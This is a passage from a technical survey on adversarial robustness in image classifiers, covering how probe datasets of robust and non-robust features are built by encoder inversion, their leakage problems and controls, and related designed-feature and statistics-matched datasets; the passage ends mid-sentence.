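Springer and colleagues conclude that networks learn non-robust features from parts of robust patterns. Their experiment cannot rule out that inversion instead leaves unrelated non-robust features in the robust images. Better inversion could remove these unrelated features, but not parts of the robust patterns. Raising the radius from 1/16 to 1 makes the encoder more robust, so it should leave fewer unrelated features behind, but the random-label network's score barely drops. This fits Springer and colleagues' explanation somewhat better.

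The row for standard training conflicts with Li and Li's results. Their standard-trained network scored about 30 points higher on the non-robust CIFAR-10 set than on the robust one, while Springer and colleagues' network scored 58.3% on the non-robust set and 69.2% on the robust set at radius 1/2. The two teams may have used different start images, and Li and Li may have tested a network more similar to their reference network, but Li and Li's paper omits the details needed to check.

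Springer and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test with other starting weights. The score of a standard network was highest at a radius of only 1/32. They think separately trained networks tend to learn the same robust features, while each standard network also learns non-robust features of its own. If they are right, a network may score low on a non-robust set because it learned different non-robust features from the reference network. Building the set from several reference networks would then reduce this problem.

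### Dependence on the training objective

A feature that helps a supervised classifier may not help a network trained another way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* compares four training objectives on robust and non-robust datasets. Supervised learning predicts the label, contrastive learning trains an encoder to represent two altered copies of an image similarly, masked image modelling fills in hidden parts of an image, and a diffusion model removes added noise. The last three methods use no labels, so the researchers fitted a linear classifier to each trained encoder on the same constructed images, then tested it on real ones. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on ordinary images, and called the ratio relative usefulness.

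| Dataset | Constructed set | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

The researchers summarise each row by its lowest value. For CIFAR-10, this is 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust one. For Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, they report 0.672 and 0.134, but the lowest values in their own rows are 0.691 and 0.074. Using the correct values strengthens their conclusion that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one training objective and are not "real" features.

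They also built non-robust sets from encoders trained without labels. With a set made from noise using a contrastive encoder, contrastive learning reached 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while supervised learning reached 18.71% and the other two methods stayed below 14%. So the non-robust features of each objective, not just supervised learning, appear to be useful mainly for that objective. But the separation is not complete. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while an attack that pushed an image's representation away from the original lowered it to 33.20%.

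These results do not contradict the definition of a useful feature, which only requires a correlation with the label. They may also be due more to the encoders than to the images. According to the appendix of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, the non-robust images could differ from their start images by at most 0.5, while the robust images had no limit. Training without labels on such images does little to make an encoder represent a change that small. If the encoder doesn't represent the change, the linear classifier cannot use it, even if the change predicts the label perfectly.

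In a probe experiment, the reference network and the tested network should therefore share a training objective. Otherwise, a contrastive network might score badly on a non-robust dataset built with a supervised encoder, yet still depend heavily on non-robust features of its own.

### Perturbations that carry no feature

An adversarial perturbation can also change one network's answer without adding anything that predicts the label on real images. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran constructed such perturbations by attacking one network while keeping the answers of others unchanged. Crawford and colleagues describe the method and repeat it. For an image with original class $y$ and target class $t$, the attack lowers

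$$\mathcal L\big(f_0(x'),t\big)+\mathcal L\big(\tilde f(x'),y\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the attacked network and $\tilde f$ is the average output of several networks trained in the same way from different starting weights. The first term moves $f_0$ towards the new class, and the second keeps the other networks at the original one.

Crawford and colleagues relabelled the resulting CIFAR-10 images with their target classes and trained new networks on them. These networks reached 11.3% accuracy on real images when the target classes were chosen at random and 7.8% when they were chosen by a fixed rule, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for networks trained on ordinary relabelled sets. The special perturbations changed the attacked network's answer, but new networks learned almost nothing about real images from them.

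Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, since they never claimed that non-robust features are the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. *Discussion and Author Responses* adds that a classifier trained on examples without useful features would not generalise to real data, because it would learn to rely on something absent from real images. In their view, Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, because the perturbations that fail to fool other networks are also the ones from which a classifier learns nothing useful.

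Crawford and colleagues call these examples adversarial bugs and propose a way to tell them from examples that use features. They compute the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the ensemble's outputs for an image $x$ and its attacked version $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$:

$$\mathrm{JS}_\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{y,t}} .$$

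Here $\rho_{y,t}$ is the average distance between the outputs for clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the attack changed the ensemble's output about as much as replacing the image with a real image of the other class would. A value near 0 indicates a bug specific to the attacked network. The experiments used an ensemble of four networks. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.10, for networks trained in four ways. A dash marks a radius with no reported result.

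| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Standard | Sharpness-aware | Standard, on a robust set | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | 40.3 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 30.9 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5 |

Building a relabelled set requires a large enough perturbation, because weak attacks on a standard network mostly produce bugs, while strong ones mostly use features. Crawford and colleagues estimate that changing the features of a standard network takes a perturbation with an average $\ell_2$ length of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.21. Ilyas and colleagues used a limit of 0.5, which is above this average but would still be too small for a fair number of images.

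Bugs also complicate comparisons between probe scores and robust accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation raised robust accuracy at a radius of 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but the average perturbation needed to change the network's features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61. Robust accuracy at a small radius can therefore rise because there are fewer bugs, without the features becoming more robust.

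In another test, which needs no ensemble, Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes from training to images that they had attacked at 16/255. Ordinary adversarial images kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Images built not to affect the other networks kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to their original class.

The ensemble measure depends on networks with different starting weights learning the same features. If each network also learns some useful non-robust features of its own, as Springer and colleagues suggest, the measure would count attacks on those features as bugs. The accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8% suggest that this does not happen often, because a new network could have learned such features from the relabelled images. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds of example.

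### Features that share directions

Superposition, a proposed cause of adversarial examples, could explain some of these bugs. An invented example shows how overlapping features could make an attack specific to one network.

Suppose a layer with 400 neurons represents 1,001 features, each as a direction of length 1, and measures a feature by taking the inner product of its activations with that direction. Two random directions in 400 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$. An attacker leaves one feature alone and changes each of the other 1,000 by 0.01, choosing every sign so that the effects add up. The measured value of the untouched feature then shifts by

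$$1{,}000\times0.05\times0.01=0.5 .$$

A second network might represent the same features with unrelated overlaps. Positive and negative effects would then mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of $\sqrt{1{,}000}\times0.05\times0.01\approx0.016$, so the attack would work on the first network but have almost no effect on the second. If both networks arranged their features the same way, the attack would transfer, and an ensemble could not distinguish it from a change to the feature itself.

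Inversion could exploit the same overlaps. Gradient descent makes whatever pixel changes bring the two representations closer, and some of these may work only because of how the reference network packs its features, so another network would not respond to them. This could be one reason a standard network scored only 58.3% on the non-robust set from another standard encoder. Inverting a robust encoder may produce fewer such changes if adversarial training reduces superposition, the effect that *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tries to explain. Nobody appears to have measured how much of an inverted image comes from interference, so this remains a hypothesis.

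### What remains in the robust set

If robust images contain only robust features, networks trained on them should withstand attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* originally reported that they hardly do. It tested networks trained on a robust CIFAR-10 set with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks that need no tuning. Robust accuracy was 3.65% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 and 0.54% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255. A 1,000-step gradient attack had given 15.71% and 6.36%, so the paper concluded that such attacks had made the robust set look better than it was.

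A later revision of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* changes the AutoAttack results to 18.93% and 12.37%. The 18.93% is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured at the same radius. At 4/255, the gradient attack now gives 14.35%, only two points more than AutoAttack's 12.37%. The original result therefore no longer supports the claim that a weak attack created most of the apparent robustness.

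Data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images, strongly affects these numbers. In the revision, robust accuracy at the $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 is 8.24% without augmentation and 19.49% with random flips and crops, while ordinary accuracy rises only from 77.82% to 81.79%. The original 3.65% is lower than even the result without augmentation, so missing augmentation alone cannot explain it. The revision retains the finding for the other objectives. At 4/255, contrastive, masked and diffusion encoders trained on robust images had robust accuracies of 0.23%, 2.73% and 2.54%, about the same as encoders trained on ordinary images.

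Even the revised numbers are far below those for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues tested whether bugs explain the gap, since a network might learn robust features from a robust set and still be vulnerable to bugs. At 8/255, fewer than one in ten successful attacks on the network trained on robust images appeared to exploit bugs. Most of the successful attacks changed features that the ensemble also used, so the network must have learned non-robust features from the robust images.

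As a further check, Crawford and colleagues inverted that network's encoder to make a second generation of images. If the network had learned robust features, the new images should have resembled their targets. They mostly resembled their start images, as images from a standard encoder do. Crawford and colleagues argue that a dataset cannot ensure that a network uses robust features, because robust patterns also contain useful non-robust ones. In the dog example, a network can learn only nine of the 100 parts.

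A robust probe set has the same weakness. A network can classify robust images well and still have almost no robustness on real images. A high score on the robust set therefore shows that the network responds to patterns a robust encoder also uses, but not that it combines them in a robust way.

### A leakage test for a new probe set

Before scoring any checkpoint, a user can check for most of these problems with a few extra networks trained separately from the reference networks.

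1. Train a classifier to predict the stored labels from the unmodified start images, and test it on start images it has not seen. Its accuracy should be at chance. A higher value means that the random pairing of start and target images went wrong.
2. Score an adversarially trained network on the non-robust set. A result above chance means that the set contains robust features strong enough to affect a probe score.
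3. Fit a linear classifier to the encoder outputs of that adversarially trained network, using half of the non-robust set, and test it on the other half and on real test images. This extends Goh's test to nonlinear features and can detect fainter traces, although nobody can prove that every output of a deep encoder is robust.
4. Train one network on randomly relabelled images and another on fixed-rule images, and score both on the robust set. Leaked robust features can raise the first score, and misleading ones lower the second, so together they give a rough range for what non-robust features contribute.
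5. Score several standard-trained networks on the non-robust set, with and without random flips and crops of its images. If the reference network scores far higher than the others, or if the flips and crops remove most of the score, the set probably contains many changes specific to the reference network.

For the robust CIFAR-10 set at radius 1/2, the results of Springer and colleagues give a range of 14.3–23.4% for step 4, so a checkpoint that scores 20% on this set may have learned no robust features. The range could be too low for a well-trained network. The network trained on random labels classified only 46.8% of real test images correctly, so it may have learned its non-robust features poorly. A fairer comparison uses an ordinary checkpoint from early in training with about the same test accuracy. If that checkpoint scores well above 23.4% on the robust set, the non-robust features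 in the relabelled images are unlikely to explain its score.

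## Checking that a high score means the feature was learned

Even if a probe set passes every leakage test, a network's score on it depends on what else the images contain, because features that the inversion does not match largely keep their values from the start image. In the two-coordinate example, we can calculate how much these leftover values affect the score.

### Competing features in one image

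There, inversion turned the starting point $(-1,-1)$ into the robust probe image $(2,-1)$ and the non-robust probe image $(-0.5,1.5)$. Both are labeled positive, like the target. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" when $x_1+b\,x_2>0$.

| Weights | Output on the robust image | Output on the non-robust image |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $2$, correct | $-0.5$, wrong |
| $(1,1)$ | $1$, correct | $1$, correct |
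| $(1,5)$ | $-3$, wrong | $7$, correct |

The classifier with weights $(1,5)$ uses the robust coordinate, since raising $x_1$ by 1 raises its output by 1, just as it does for the other two classifiers. It fails the robust image because the second coordinate still has its negative starting value and is weighted five times as heavily. With weights $(1,b)$, the outputs are $2-b$ on the robust image and $-0.5+1.5b$ on the non-robust image, so the classifier passes the first when $b<2$ and the second when $b>1/3$. These results depend only on the ratio of the two weights, so they don't measure the size of either.

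A probe curve can therefore fall even though the network hasn't unlearned the feature. If the first weight, which is on the robust feature, stays at 1 while $b$ grows from 0 to 5 during training, the classifier starts to misclassify the robust image when $b$ reaches 2.

A classifier can also withstand an attack and still score as if it had not learned the robust feature. With weights $(1,3)$, the output on the robust image is $-1$, which is wrong. On the target $(2,1)$ the output is 5, and the worst permitted perturbation, of length 1.5, lowers it by only $1.5\sqrt{10}\approx4.7$, so it stays positive.

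Starting from the neutral point $(0,0)$ removes the competition. The robust encoder then gives $(2,0)$, and the standard encoder gives about $(0.27,1.35)$. Every classifier with a positive weight on $x_1$ now passes on the robust image, however large $b$ is. But the classifier with weights $(1,0)$ also passes on the non-robust image, because nothing offsets the small value of 0.27 in the robust coordinate.

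### Low non-robust scores after adversarial training

When inversion starts from photographs, an adversarially trained network will score low on the non-robust set almost by definition. Let $h(x)$ be the tested network's answer for an image $x$, and let the set have $K$ equally common labels. The network can only give the target's label $y$ on the finished image $x'$ if it already gave that label on the start image $x_0$ or if its answer changed along the way. So

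$$\Pr[h(x')=y]\ \le\ \Pr[h(x_0)=y]+\Pr[h(x')\ne h(x_0)]\ =\ \frac1K+\Pr[h(x')\ne h(x_0)].$$

The first term is $1/K$ because the experimenter chose the start image without regard to the label. The second term is small if the images stay close to their start images and changes of that size rarely alter the tested network's prediction. Images tend to stay close with a standard encoder. On CIFAR-10, where $K = 10$, a network whose prediction changes on 5% of the images can score at most 15%.

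Springer and colleagues started from test photographs and measured 9.93% for an adversarially trained network. Li and Li's 10.88% would have the same explanation if they also started from photographs. Neither result shows that adversarial training removed the non-robust features. A classifier with weights $(1,0.2)$ misclassifies the non-robust image, with an output of $-0.2$, but its output still depends on the non-robust coordinate.

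The score gives new information only about images that moved farther than the distance over which the network is robust. The experimenter should therefore measure the distance $\lVert x'-x_0\rVert_2$ for each image and score the distant ones separately. Starting from noise does not avoid the problem completely, because the inequality holds for any start chosen without regard to the label. But adversarial training does not guarantee stable predictions on noise, so the second term could be larger.

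### Similarity to the reference encoder

An inverted image differs from its target only in ways that have little effect on the reference encoder. Another network gives the right answer if these differences don't change its answer. The score therefore partly measures how similar that network is to the reference encoder.

A reference network should be as accurate on its own inversions as on the targets, whatever features it uses. In Springer and colleagues' results, the network trained at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1/2 scored 86.5% on both ordinary test images and the robust set for that radius, so it was probably the reference network used to make that set. It scored about 70% on the sets made with encoders trained at radii of 1/4 and 1.

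In the opposite case, a network relies on non-robust features that the reference lacks. Suppose the example has a third coordinate, with target $(2,1,1)$ and start $(-1,-1,-1)$. Inverting the encoder $x_1+5x_2$ gives $(-0.5,1.5,-1)$. A network that computes $x_1+5x_3$ is as easy to attack as the reference but outputs $-5.5$ on this image, so the non-robust set does not reveal the feature this network relies on most.

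A rising curve on the non-robust set can therefore mean that the tested network is learning non-robust features in general, or only that it is becoming more like the particular standard-trained network used as the reference. The second explanation is quite likely, given how networks change during training. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared a network at each epoch with the same network at the end of training. On CIFAR-10, the first two of its three blocks of layers came close to their final state within about ten epochs, and the deeper layers took longer. If the final network resembles the reference, a probe score could rise over the same epochs whatever kind of feature the reference uses.

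### How well inverted images carry over

Research on model metamers shows how often one network recognises images made by inverting another. A model metamer is an image or sound that a network represents like a natural one at some layer, although the two can look completely different. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by inversion, starting from white noise. They kept a metamer only if the network represented it much more like the natural image than it represented random pairs of images like each other, and if it gave the metamer and the natural image the same label.

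They then showed each network's metamers to all the other networks. The others generally did not recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, but recognised more of those from adversarially trained versions. In the network used to generate them, the metamers' representations typically correlated almost perfectly with those of the original inputs, so poor inversion does not explain the failures. Feather and colleagues conclude that standard networks ignore some changes that other networks detect, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

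In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment much closer to a probe test. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, some in the standard way and some adversarially with an $\ell_2$ radius of 1. They inverted one network on 1,000 training images, starting from noise, and counted how often a second network gave the same answer as the first.

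| Reference network | Tested network | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard, different starting weights | 34.7% and 52.1% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, different starting weights | 89.1% and 90.1% |
| Adversarial | Standard | 55.5% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 14.0% |

The first two rows have two values because each network in a pair served once as the reference. Agreement nearly equals a probe score when the reference classifies its targets correctly, as a standard-trained network usually does on training images.

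Two standard networks that differ only in their random starting weights agree on about half the images or fewer. Swapping the reference and the tested network changes the result by 17 points. That is twice the 8.5-point gap that Li and Li report between the two probe scores for standard training on SVHN. An 8.5-point gap measured with one reference of each kind could come from the choice of reference.

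The table also shows why a standard-trained network's two probe scores are hard to compare. The standard network scores higher on the robust images (55.5%) than on another standard network's images (34.7% or 52.1%), but this doesn't necessarily mean that it relies more on robust features. The scores also fit Springer and colleagues' view that networks tend to share robust features, while each standard network has some non-robust features of its own.

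One remedy is to replace the reference network's own score as the ceiling for rescaling with the score of a second network, trained exactly like the reference but from different starting weights. For the robust set in the table, the ceiling would be about 90%. With chance at 10%, the standard network's rescaled score would be $(55.5-10)/(90-10)\approx0.57$. On the non-robust set, a fully trained standard network would score about 1 because a network of the same kind sets the ceiling. The new ceiling therefore helps to determine when each curve rises, but not which kind of feature a standard network ends up using more.

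### Similarity on ordinary images is not enough

Comparing two networks on ordinary photographs can miss reference dependence. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common index for this comparison, is near 1 when two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. Nanda and colleagues found a CKA of 0.967 between their two standard networks and 0.937 between their two adversarially trained ones, so CKA does not reveal the difference in the table.

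They therefore proposed a measure that uses inverted images. For a reference $g$ and a tested network $h$, it compares how $h$ represents a batch of original images $X$ with how it represents their inversions $X'$, and averages over $k$ batches:

$$\mathrm{STIR}(h\mid g)=\frac1k\sum_{X'}\mathrm{CKA}\big(h(X),\,h(X')\big).$$

This measure was about 0.6 for the standard pair and 0.94 for the adversarially trained pair. It uses the encoder's outputs, not the final answers, so an experimenter can report it next to the probe score to see whether the tested network represents the inverted images and their targets similarly.

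Nanda and colleagues compared networks trained with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART, the last two being variants that use different loss functions. All three networks had similar ordinary and robust accuracy, but only the ordinary adversarial training and TRADES networks shared a high degree of invariance. A robust set made with MART could therefore give different scores from one made with ordinary adversarial training.

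Choosing the most robust reference network may not solve this. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's robustness and how well people recognised its metamers ($\rho=0.31$, $p=0.099$). Other networks tend to recognise the same metamers as people do, so they may not classify a more robust reference's metamers any better.

The choice of norm may matter less. Cianfarani and colleagues found that a network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and one trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were about as similar as two networks trained against the same attack. But they measured similarity with CKA on ordinary and attacked photographs, and that comparison can miss differences that appear on inverted images.

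Shared invariance can also fall and then rise again during training. In *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. Using the ImageNet-trained network as the reference, they tracked how much of its invariance each layer lost. In the later layers, this loss of invariance peaked in the early epochs and then shrank, while test accuracy rose gradually. Scores on a probe set made from the reference network might have dipped and recovered in such a run. With only one reference, nobody could tell whether the network had changed how much it used a kind of feature or had temporarily departed from the reference network's version of it.

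### Using several references

How an experimenter combines several reference encoders matters. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) inverted several networks at once by switching to the next network every ten steps. Other networks recognised 41.9% of the resulting late-layer metamers on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments with single networks.

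Inverting several encoders together could defeat the purpose of a non-robust set. When Lukas and colleagues did this with four standard convolutional networks, the images looked natural and recognisable, even for late layers. Descent apparently had to make changes that a person can see in order to match the representations of all four encoders, and such changes probably include robust features. Building a separate non-robust set from each standard encoder and reporting the average and spread of the scores is safer.

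Joint inversion is better suited to robust sets, but looking at the images is not enough to check them. Robust vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, gave natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise.

The search method also affects how well images carry over to other networks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares metamers with images found by a gradient-free search. For the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, other networks recognised the gradient-free images far better than the metamers, even though the gradient-free images lay farther from the originals. Poor recognition of metamers is therefore partly due to the search method, not just the network that produced them.

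An experimenter can also search for images on which two networks disagree. Nanda and colleagues optimized images to match the reference network's representation of an original image while pushing the tested network's representation away from its own representation of that original. Their measure then fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the two adversarially trained networks. Even a score near 90% therefore applies to the images that gradient descent finds from a random start and does not mean that the two networks ignore all the same changes.

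### Unfamiliar images

Inverted images often have grain or odd colours that photographs lack, and these can lower a score even when the features the network has learned are unchanged. For example, suppose a network's output for "truck" is 3 on both a photograph and an inverted image of a truck, but the grain raises its output for "frog" from 0 to 4. The network then classifies the inverted image as a frog, although its truck features still work. If grain is the cause, wrong answers will tend to fall in a few classes, regardless of the target and start images.

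Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues give some idea of how large such an effect can be. Their network trained on robust images had a robust accuracy about 14 points lower on the original test images than on robust versions of them. A probe experiment reverses this shift between training and test images and usually measures accuracy without an attack, so the gap can't be used to correct probe scores.

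The probe set can be used to estimate how many errors the reconstruction itself causes. The experimenter picks start images at random, so about one in ten CIFAR-10 probe images starts from an image of the target's own class. In these images the start and the target have the same label, so competition between classes cannot explain a low score. If a network gets 94% of ordinary test images right but only 60% of these, the reconstruction is causing many errors. A set of 10,000 probe images contains about 1,000 of these, enough to measure the accuracy to within two or three percentage points. The estimate may be too low, because turning one truck into another probably takes smaller changes than turning a frog into a truck, and so leaves fewer artefacts.

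### Controls

Each control in the table tests a different explanation for a score. Apart from the new reference encoders, they require little extra training.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Count how often the answer matches the start image's label | The score is low because the start image's features outweigh the chosen ones |
| Score images whose start and target share a class separately | The score is low because the images are unfamiliar |
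| Use a second start point, such as a grey image or noise | The network uses the feature, but competition hides it |
| Score an untrained network | The score comes from the images or the architecture and not from training |
| Use reference encoders with other starting weights and architectures | The score reflects similarity to one reference |
| Take target and start images from outside the training set | The network has memorised the images |
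| Use encoders trained at several attack radii | The result depends on where one draws the line between robust and non-robust |

The untrained network is a weak control because it often gives almost every image the same answer, so it scores about 10% on a balanced ten-class set whatever the images contain. A stricter control keeps the encoder's random weights and trains only the last layer on ordinary photographs. If this network scores 30% on a probe set, a checkpoint that also scores 30% may not have learned any features in its encoder.

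If the reference and the tested network trained on the same photographs, they may have picked up the same accidental patterns, and holding out images does not prevent this. Training the two networks on separate halves of the data would test for it, but would make both less accurate.

The next table shows invented results for four networks, each with 94% accuracy on ordinary test images. The robust probe set has ten classes and starts from photographs. The columns for the target's label and the starting photograph's label exclude images where the two labels match.

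| Network | Target's label | Start's label | Same-class starts | Target's label, second reference | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 10% | 91% | 72% | The network responds to features that both references use, and these usually outweigh what remains of the start image. |
| B | 30% | 62% | 91% | 28% | The start image's features usually win, so the network may still use the chosen ones. |
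| C | 30% | 8% | 45% | 27% | The network handles these images badly, so the score says little about its features. |
| D | 75% | 10% | 91% | 25% | The network resembles the first reference, and the high score may not extend to other robust features. |

Without the controls, A and D would look the same, as would B and C. To test whether network B uses the chosen features, the experimenter can repeat the test from a grey start. If the score rose to 80%, that would show that B's output responds to the features when little else competes with them, provided that the leakage tests also hold for the new images. If the score stayed near 30%, and B still classified grey-start images made with its own encoder, competition would not be the main cause of the low score, and B would probably respond only weakly to the features.

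The same test helps explain why a score changes during training. Suppose a run looks like network B at epoch 5 and like network A at epoch 20. If the score from a grey start was already high at epoch 5, the network had learned the robust features by then, and the later rise came from a change in their weight relative to other features.

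## Using probe sets with features or statistics set by design

Inverted images need many checks because nobody knows exactly what they contain. Experimenters can remove much of this uncertainty by choosing the contents in advance. They can draw pictures whose features vary independently, or generate versions of a real dataset that keep only some of its statistics, such as the average value of each pixel in each class.

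### Images whose features vary independently

Hermann and Lampinen built their synthetic images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They drew each shape within a 128 by 128 pixel square, rotated it by up to 45 degrees in either direction, and placed it at random in a 224 by 224 image. They then added a separately rotated texture and a colour. They made 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, for a total of 100,000 images. Because the experimenters choose the combinations, they can make any feature predict the label perfectly, partly or not at all.

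In their first experiment, one feature determined the label and the other two were unrelated to it. Each network learned seven classes from 3,430 pictures, an average of ten for each combination of seven shapes, seven textures and seven colours. The validation pictures had values of the two unrelated features that were absent from the training pictures, so a colour classifier might have to name the colour of a triangle after training only on other shapes.

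Hermann and Lampinen fitted linear decoders to the upper layers before and after training. In an untrained AlexNet, the decoders decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Accuracy was lower for shape and lowest for texture, but both were above the chance level of 14.3%. Training made the target feature easier to decode, unless decoding was already perfect. It made the other two features harder to decode, but accuracy stayed above chance. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern.

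When one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second predicted it in only some pictures, training usually left the second as decodable as before or made it less decodable. The second feature became slightly more decodable only when it matched the label in 90% of pictures.

Decodability is the weakest sense in which a network can have learned a feature. For a stronger test, Hermann and Lampinen used inputs of 32 binary digits. Half the digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature based on exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single linear layer cannot compute XOR. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, and they varied the easy feature's match rate between 50% and 100%. They then tested each trained network on probe datasets in which only one of the two features still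 predicted the label.

If the easy feature matches the label 80% of the time and the hard feature 90%, a network that uses only the easy feature scores 80% on the easy probe set and 50% on the hard one. A network that uses only the hard feature scores 50% and 90%, respectively. Using only the hard feature is the better strategy, and if the two features' errors are independent, no combination of them does better. Yet at this setting the networks relied more on the easy feature.

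These experiments compare networks before and after training, but an experimenter could use the same inputs at every checkpoint. Designed features can also be more abstract than colour or shape. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) uses similar pictures, without the random rotation, and adds tasks that depend on relations between several objects.

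### Randomising one feature at a time

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes with it. One of their datasets has 50 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly. The first coordinate needs a single threshold, because positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1. The two classes alternate in five bands along each of the other 49, so a classifier needs four pieces. An image version places a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck.

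To measure how much a classifier $f$ relies on a group $S$ of coordinates, Shah and colleagues replace those coordinates with the ones from another randomly chosen example $x'$, and leave the rest of the input and the label unchanged:

$$\text{randomised accuracy}(S)=\Pr\big[f(x'_S,\;x_{\text{rest}})=y\big].$$

If $S$ is the digit, randomising it puts a zero above half the trucks, and only the vehicle still predicts the label. The randomised images therefore form a probe dataset for vehicles. Each half of an image comes from the ordinary data and only the pairing is new, so the images contain no grain or odd colours.

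Shah and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing between two equally common classes. On their synthetic data and on the stacked images, the area fell to 0.5 when they randomised the simplest feature and stayed at 1 when they randomised all the others.

A chance-level score on the vehicle probe could mean that the network uses the vehicle but the digit outweighs it. To rule this out, Shah and colleagues compared the network's raw outputs, before it chooses a class, with and without randomised complex features. The distribution of these outputs was essentially unchanged. If the vehicle had even a modest influence, a conflicting vehicle would have shifted the outputs without changing the answers. The same comparison would help with an inverted set whenever a low score might be due to competition between features.

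In another dataset, networks still relied on the simplest feature, the first coordinate, even though it was also the least reliable. Its values are uninformative for 10% of the examples, so it allows at most 95% accuracy, while the other coordinates still allow 100%.

Adversarial training did not solve the problem on these datasets. This limits how far one can generalise from Li and Li's patch model, where adversarial training does lead a network to learn robust features. A single filter can detect a robust feature in that model, whereas a more robust classifier for Shah and colleagues' data has to combine the simple coordinate with several complex ones, which is apparently harder to learn.

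### Pictures in which shape and texture disagree

A probe picture can also contain two features that indicate different classes, such as the outline of a cat filled with the texture of elephant skin. The experimenter counts how often the network gives the shape's class and how often it gives the texture's class. Suppose a network gives the shape's class on 150 of 1,000 such pictures, the texture's class on 450, and some other class on the remaining 400. Its preference for shape is $150/(150+450)=25\%$. This figure excludes the 400 pictures on which the network gave neither class, so the experimenter should report their number as well.

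*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) concludes that image classifiers rely too much on texture, though researchers had commonly assumed they recognise overall shape. It also introduces Stylized-ImageNet, a training set that makes networks rely more on shape. Burgert and colleagues later disputed the claim about texture. The features a network encodes can also differ from those it relies on to classify images. Hermann and Lampinen cite an earlier finding that shape is easier to decode than texture from the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet.

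Conflict pictures do not separate robust from non-robust features. A zebra's black and white stripes are a texture, but they would still be clear if each pixel value changed by 8/255.

### Copies that keep only some statistics

An experimenter can specify which statistics of the data a probe set keeps, instead of naming features. First-order statistics are the average values of individual pixels in each class. Second-order statistics also include the covariances, which describe how pairs of pixel values vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixel values.

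Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that networks first classify images using low-order statistics and only later use higher-order ones. They trained networks on copies of CIFAR-10 and tested them on the real images. For the simplest copies, they sampled each class from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real images in that class. For more realistic copies, they used image-generating networks, one per class, and a public dataset of images from a diffusion model.

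They trained a ResNet-18 from the same initial weights on each copy and on the real training set. The network trained on Gaussian copies matched the accuracy of the one trained on real images for about 50 steps, the network trained on copies from the generating networks for about 1,000, and the network trained on diffusion images for about 2,000. So for the first 50 steps, information in the photographs beyond means and covariances made no difference to test accuracy. When the ResNet-18 had already been trained on ImageNet, the networks trained on copies fell behind in the same order.

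Refinetti and colleagues explain the order with a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. Write $m$ for the difference between the two class averages and $\Sigma$ for the covariance within the classes. The neuron's weights first align with

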